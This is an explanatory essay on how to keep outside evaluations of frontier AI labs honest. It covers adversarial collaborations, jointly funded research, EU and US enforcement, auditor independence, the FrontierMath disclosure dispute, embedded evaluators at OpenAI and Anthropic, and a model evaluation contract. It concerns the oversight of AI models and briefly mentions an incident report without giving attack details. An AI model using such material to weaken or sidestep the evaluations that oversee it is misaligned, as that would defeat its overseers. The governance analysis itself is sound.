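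In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance on what would settle the question. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a neutral party, and published the result in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people, and for most people it kept rising with income.

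Someone who thinks labs exaggerate danger and someone who thinks they hide it could design a test of a model together. Each would look for design choices that favoured the other's view, so nobody would need to decide beforehand which of them was right. This is slow and depends on finding opponents who are willing to be proved wrong. It also fails if the opponents share a bias, as two employees of rival labs might.

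The same idea can be applied to funding by having opposed interests pay for research jointly. The Health Effects Institute, founded in Boston in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution, and the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry share its core costs. The agency regulates exhaust fumes and the industry makes engines, so each has reason to object to research that favours the other. Neither funder chooses the studies or approves the results, and the institute publishes both favourable and unfavourable findings.

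In the 1990s, industry groups disputed two large American studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. The institute arranged for a new team to reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team broadly confirmed the findings. The motor industry had helped pay for the reanalysis, so it could hardly dismiss the result as the work of its opponents.

An AI version would need at least one funder who would object to exaggerated danger and at least one who would object to false reassurance. Nobody would then have to settle what the labs want. The beginners' trial came close to this by accident, since the labs' industry body and Sentinel Bio probably preferred different results. The arrangement fails if the funders share a preference, such as avoiding a question that would embarrass them all, or if one side withdraws its money. It is also the most expensive option, because it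 needs a permanent staff and years of funding.

### What to choose on a small budget

Suppose a foundation can afford one modest study of a frontier lab's model. It should first ask whether the lab's preference is clear for the claim it wants to test. If the claim is that the lab's safeguards work, the lab almost certainly wants a reassuring result, so the foundation can spend its money on checking reassuring results closely. If the preference is unclear, this order makes sense:

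1. Get the lab to give up any veto over publication and to sign a statement of what each result will mean. Both cost only time. If the lab will agree to only one, the statement matters more when either result would help it, and the publication terms matter more when one result would hurt it badly.
2. Register the analysis, pay the researchers a fixed fee, and have the lab log every change to the model and its filters during the study.
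3. Pay someone with no ties to the lab or the foundation to repeat the analysis from the raw records, which is much cheaper than repeating the experiment.
4. Repeat the experiment only for claims that depend on the direction of bias, such as whether Anthropic's progress has really doubled in speed.
5. If the opponents are willing, turn that repeat into an adversarial collaboration. Joint funding is worth setting up only when several funders expect to commission many studies.

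## Make safeguards binding where no regulator enforces them

A lab can agree to all of these safeguards and then drop one when it becomes inconvenient. A drug company cannot do that as easily, because the FDA requires a study, discusses beforehand what it will measure, sees the data and can refuse approval. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), critics liken letting AI companies write their own rules to letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance. To hold a lab to its promises without such a regulator, someone else has to require the study, fix in advance what it will measure, see the data and impose a penalty.

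### What governments can enforce at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to the source code. A company that refuses or breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

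The Commission therefore has access to data and can impose a penalty. The Act also makes developers of the most capable models evaluate them for serious risks, but leaves them a lot of freedom to decide what to test and what counts as passing. A voluntary code of practice narrows that freedom. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies that sign the code must obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume that they comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese AI companies had not signed when the paper came out in January.

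In the United States, Illinois comes closest to requiring a study. Its SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so the state doesn't need to know which finding a lab prefers. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and a biased researcher can usually meet that test.

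Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the auditors. SB 813 would originally have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill was written to make frontier labs hire an auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalty for companies that break it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged in it to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). President Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the signatories didn't settle how the reviews should work. A company could therefore satisfy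 the accord with an auditor that sees very little. Since October, the most concrete changes have come from contracts between the labs and outside evaluators.

### Who could enforce a rule instead

Any substitute for a regulator has to settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who may publish and who can withdraw. The table gives the likely answers for the substitutes available now.

| Substitute | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish | Who can walk away |
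|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a lab | The lab | The lab or a charity | Whoever the contract names | Both sides, on the agreed terms |
| Evaluators' own rules | The lab | Donors, in METR's case | The evaluator, after redactions | Both sides |
| Auditor standards | The lab, from an approved list | Usually the lab | The auditor, in a standard form | The lab, unless a law or customer requires an audit |
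| Journals | The researchers | The researchers' funders | The editors | The lab, which can publish on its own website |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, if it wants to | The insurer, or a lab willing to go uninsured |
| Investors | The company's board | The company | The company, under securities law | Investors, by selling |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Several funders | The researchers | Any funder, or a lab that refuses access |

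A lab can refuse to take part in any of these safeguards, so it helps to ask how much refusing each one would hurt the lab.

A court will enforce a contract, but existing contracts have often protected the lab. Reuters saw one that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the evidence of a model's danger is confidential, the company can block its publication. Evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and in secret, according to Brundage and colleagues, and they need the labs' goodwill to test future models. They may therefore soften a finding without being asked.

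METR takes no payment from the labs and doesn't need their money, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it still has to consider whether labs will invite it back. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report that METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, wrote about the Hugging Face attack. The researchers also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. However, Reuters reports that they acknowledged the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. That pressure remains even when researchers refuse payment, whichever finding the lab prefers.

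Rules shared by many evaluators would help, because a lab turned down by one could not simply hire another. Eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on such rules. Under its first standard, AEF-1, payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The Forum has no authority over labs or over evaluators that decline to adopt the standard.

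Brundage and colleagues want a full auditing profession and describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which is about the best current practice, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and could catch a company that published only its favourable test results. An audit at that level might cost $1 million or more, by a rough estimate, which is very little for a company worth over $1 trillion. At the third, someone other than the company under audit has to pay.

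They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the lab, and audit firms not to depend on any one client. Financial auditors often consider it risky to get 10% or 15% of their annual fees from one client, but there are so few frontier labs that AI auditors would struggle to stay below that. To enforce these rules, Brundage and colleagues propose an official body that could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Creating it would need legislation or at least government approval.

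They also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. This needs care when the sponsor's preference is unknown, so "adverse" should mean adverse to whatever the company is claiming. If a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release but won't show the evidence, the auditor should refuse to confirm the danger, just as it would refuse to confirm a claim that the model was safe.

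Auditors also need agreed tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Governments have begun to issue guidance for outside evaluators, such as the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on data kept out of their training sets and publishes the results, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). Developers decide whether to submit a model.

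The journals that got drug companies to register their trials have less influence over frontier labs, which publish most of their risk findings in their own reports and lose little if a journal rejects their work.

An insurer has a better reason to want the truth, because it pays claims it hadn't priced in if it underestimates the danger and loses customers to cheaper insurers if it overestimates it. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits. But insurers can't cover the largest catastrophes, as Anthropic told its investors, and they have no reason to publish what they learn.

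Investors usually sue after losing money, so they mostly police hidden dangers. Hardly any of these enforcers have a strong reason to expose a false alarm. A rival lab or an open-weight developer might, so a pooled fund should include one.

The best evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within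 the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also make factories accept an auditor, which nobody in the United States can yet do to an AI lab.

### FrontierMath and the missing disclosure

In November 2024 Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hard, original mathematics problems on which the best models then scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. After that announcement, Epoch acknowledged for the first time in its paper that OpenAI had supported the work. In January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's support, Epoch said that OpenAI had also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

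Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding some of them as a check. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company hadn't trained on the problems or used them to guide o3's development.

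In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored about 10%. That doesn't show that anyone cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, which may also have used more computing power. But when OpenAI announced its December score, readers had no way to know that the company had seen most of the answers.

Under a rule against secrecy about funding and access, mathematicians could have considered OpenAI's role when deciding whether to contribute, and readers could have discounted the score as soon as OpenAI announced it. The rule would also have helped Epoch, since an evaluator that can't accept a secrecy clause doesn't have to argue against one. AEF-1 would have required Epoch to disclose the funding, but it didn't exist yet, and Epoch was not one of the Forum's founding members. Even with disclosure, OpenAI would still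 have had the answers. To prevent that, Epoch would have needed to withhold a larger set of problems from the start and run the test itself. A written promise not to train on the problems would have been better than a verbal one, though still hard to check.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company.

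OpenAI disputed this. A spokesman, Rob Friedlander, said the team did rigorous analysis of how people use AI and how it affects the economy, including where disruption might arise. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in a memo that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects. He also argued that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish research.

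Both accounts could be true. A company can sincerely prefer solving a problem to describing it and still publish fewer papers about lost jobs. OpenAI's preferred finding is fairly clear here, because evidence that AI destroys jobs would alarm legislators and the public. A reader should therefore worry more about missing papers than about errors in the published ones.

Disclosure would not have helped, because everyone knew who employed the economists. A public list of projects, made before the results came in, would have shown which ones never appeared. A stronger rule would have let researchers publish after a fixed period, even if they had left the company. Neither rule stops a company from choosing harmless questions or closing the team. Outside economists could study the questions the company avoided, but only if OpenAI gave them the same usage data.

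### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

People who had done this kind of work for governments had doubts. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, noted in the Los Angeles Times that the companies proposed to write their own auditing rules and pick the evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. He found it "a little ambiguous" what embedding meant, and asked whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Andrew Strait, who had recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, said that AI, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation, has no universal standards for safety tests.

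The negotiations gave them some support. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this wasn't accurate for all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text and only redacted confidential information.

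The terms that followed differ a lot:

| Evaluator and lab | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly question its redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
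| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on one set of alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Under the terms described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, only METR's arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic says the other partnerships are at an early stage, and it may give SecureBio more freedom later. The arrangement with Faculty, a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture, is the most open to doubt. Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued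 in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab.

OpenAI announced its terms for outside evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's, since the projects are short and the evaluators can't read internal Slack messages. METR will study one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. The fourth evaluator is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments or test a claim that OpenAI might exaggerate for publicity, such as how well its models hack.

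Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the research teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms it describes come from the announcements. OpenAI says that its protocols, which it wrote with input from the evaluators, balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that such arrangements are not yet standardised.

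Stosz now works at Transluce, which has accepted some of the limits he worried about. That may be sensible for a first project, with a longer one planned for early 2027. It also shows that evaluators can insist on little when the alternative is no access at all.

Outside evaluators' access depends on staff as well as contracts. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to say less to evaluators.

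### A model contract

A lab is most likely to accept strict terms when it needs other people's trust, as OpenAI will before it sells shares next year. The clauses below would suit a study of one model by one outside evaluator.

1. Disclosure: "Either party may publish this contract, the source and amount of the money, and what each party can see, from the day of signing." This would have prevented the secrecy over FrontierMath.
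2. Staff: "The evaluator chooses its own team and which of the lab's employees to interview. The lab may object to a team member only over security or a conflict of interest, and in writing."
3. Payment: "A third party holds the whole fee before work starts and releases it on fixed dates, whatever the evaluator finds. The evaluator takes no other business from the lab until two years after the study."
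4. Outcome: "Before the evaluator receives access, both parties register the measure, the number of attempts and what each possible result will mean." *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations, could serve as a template. It also gives evaluators a way to document and justify departures from the plan.
5. Access: "The lab provides the models, records and private interviews listed in the annex, and logs every change to the system during the study. The evaluator may publish a list of whatever the lab refuses."
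6. Publication: "The evaluator publishes within 60 days of finishing. The lab has 14 days to point out errors, and the evaluator prints any objection it rejects."
7. Redaction: "The lab may remove personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It may not remove a success rate or the number of attempts. An arbitrator named here settles disputes within 10 days."
8. Retaliation: "The lab will not punish an employee for answering the evaluator's questions through the agreed channel."
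9. Withdrawal: "If the lab ends the study early, the evaluator keeps the fee and publishes what it has. The lab pays an agreed sum into a fund for independent research." American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so it should roughly match the cost of starting again elsewhere.
10. Enforcement: "A funder or insurer named here may also enforce this contract." An evaluator that hopes to test the lab's next model may not want to sue over this one, so someone who doesn't need access should have the right to do so.

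Labs will probably resist the redaction clause most, because evidence that a model is dangerous can also show a competitor how to build it. If an evaluator has to give something up, it should accept narrower access before a veto over publication, because it can tell readers what it wasn't able to see only if it is free to publish.
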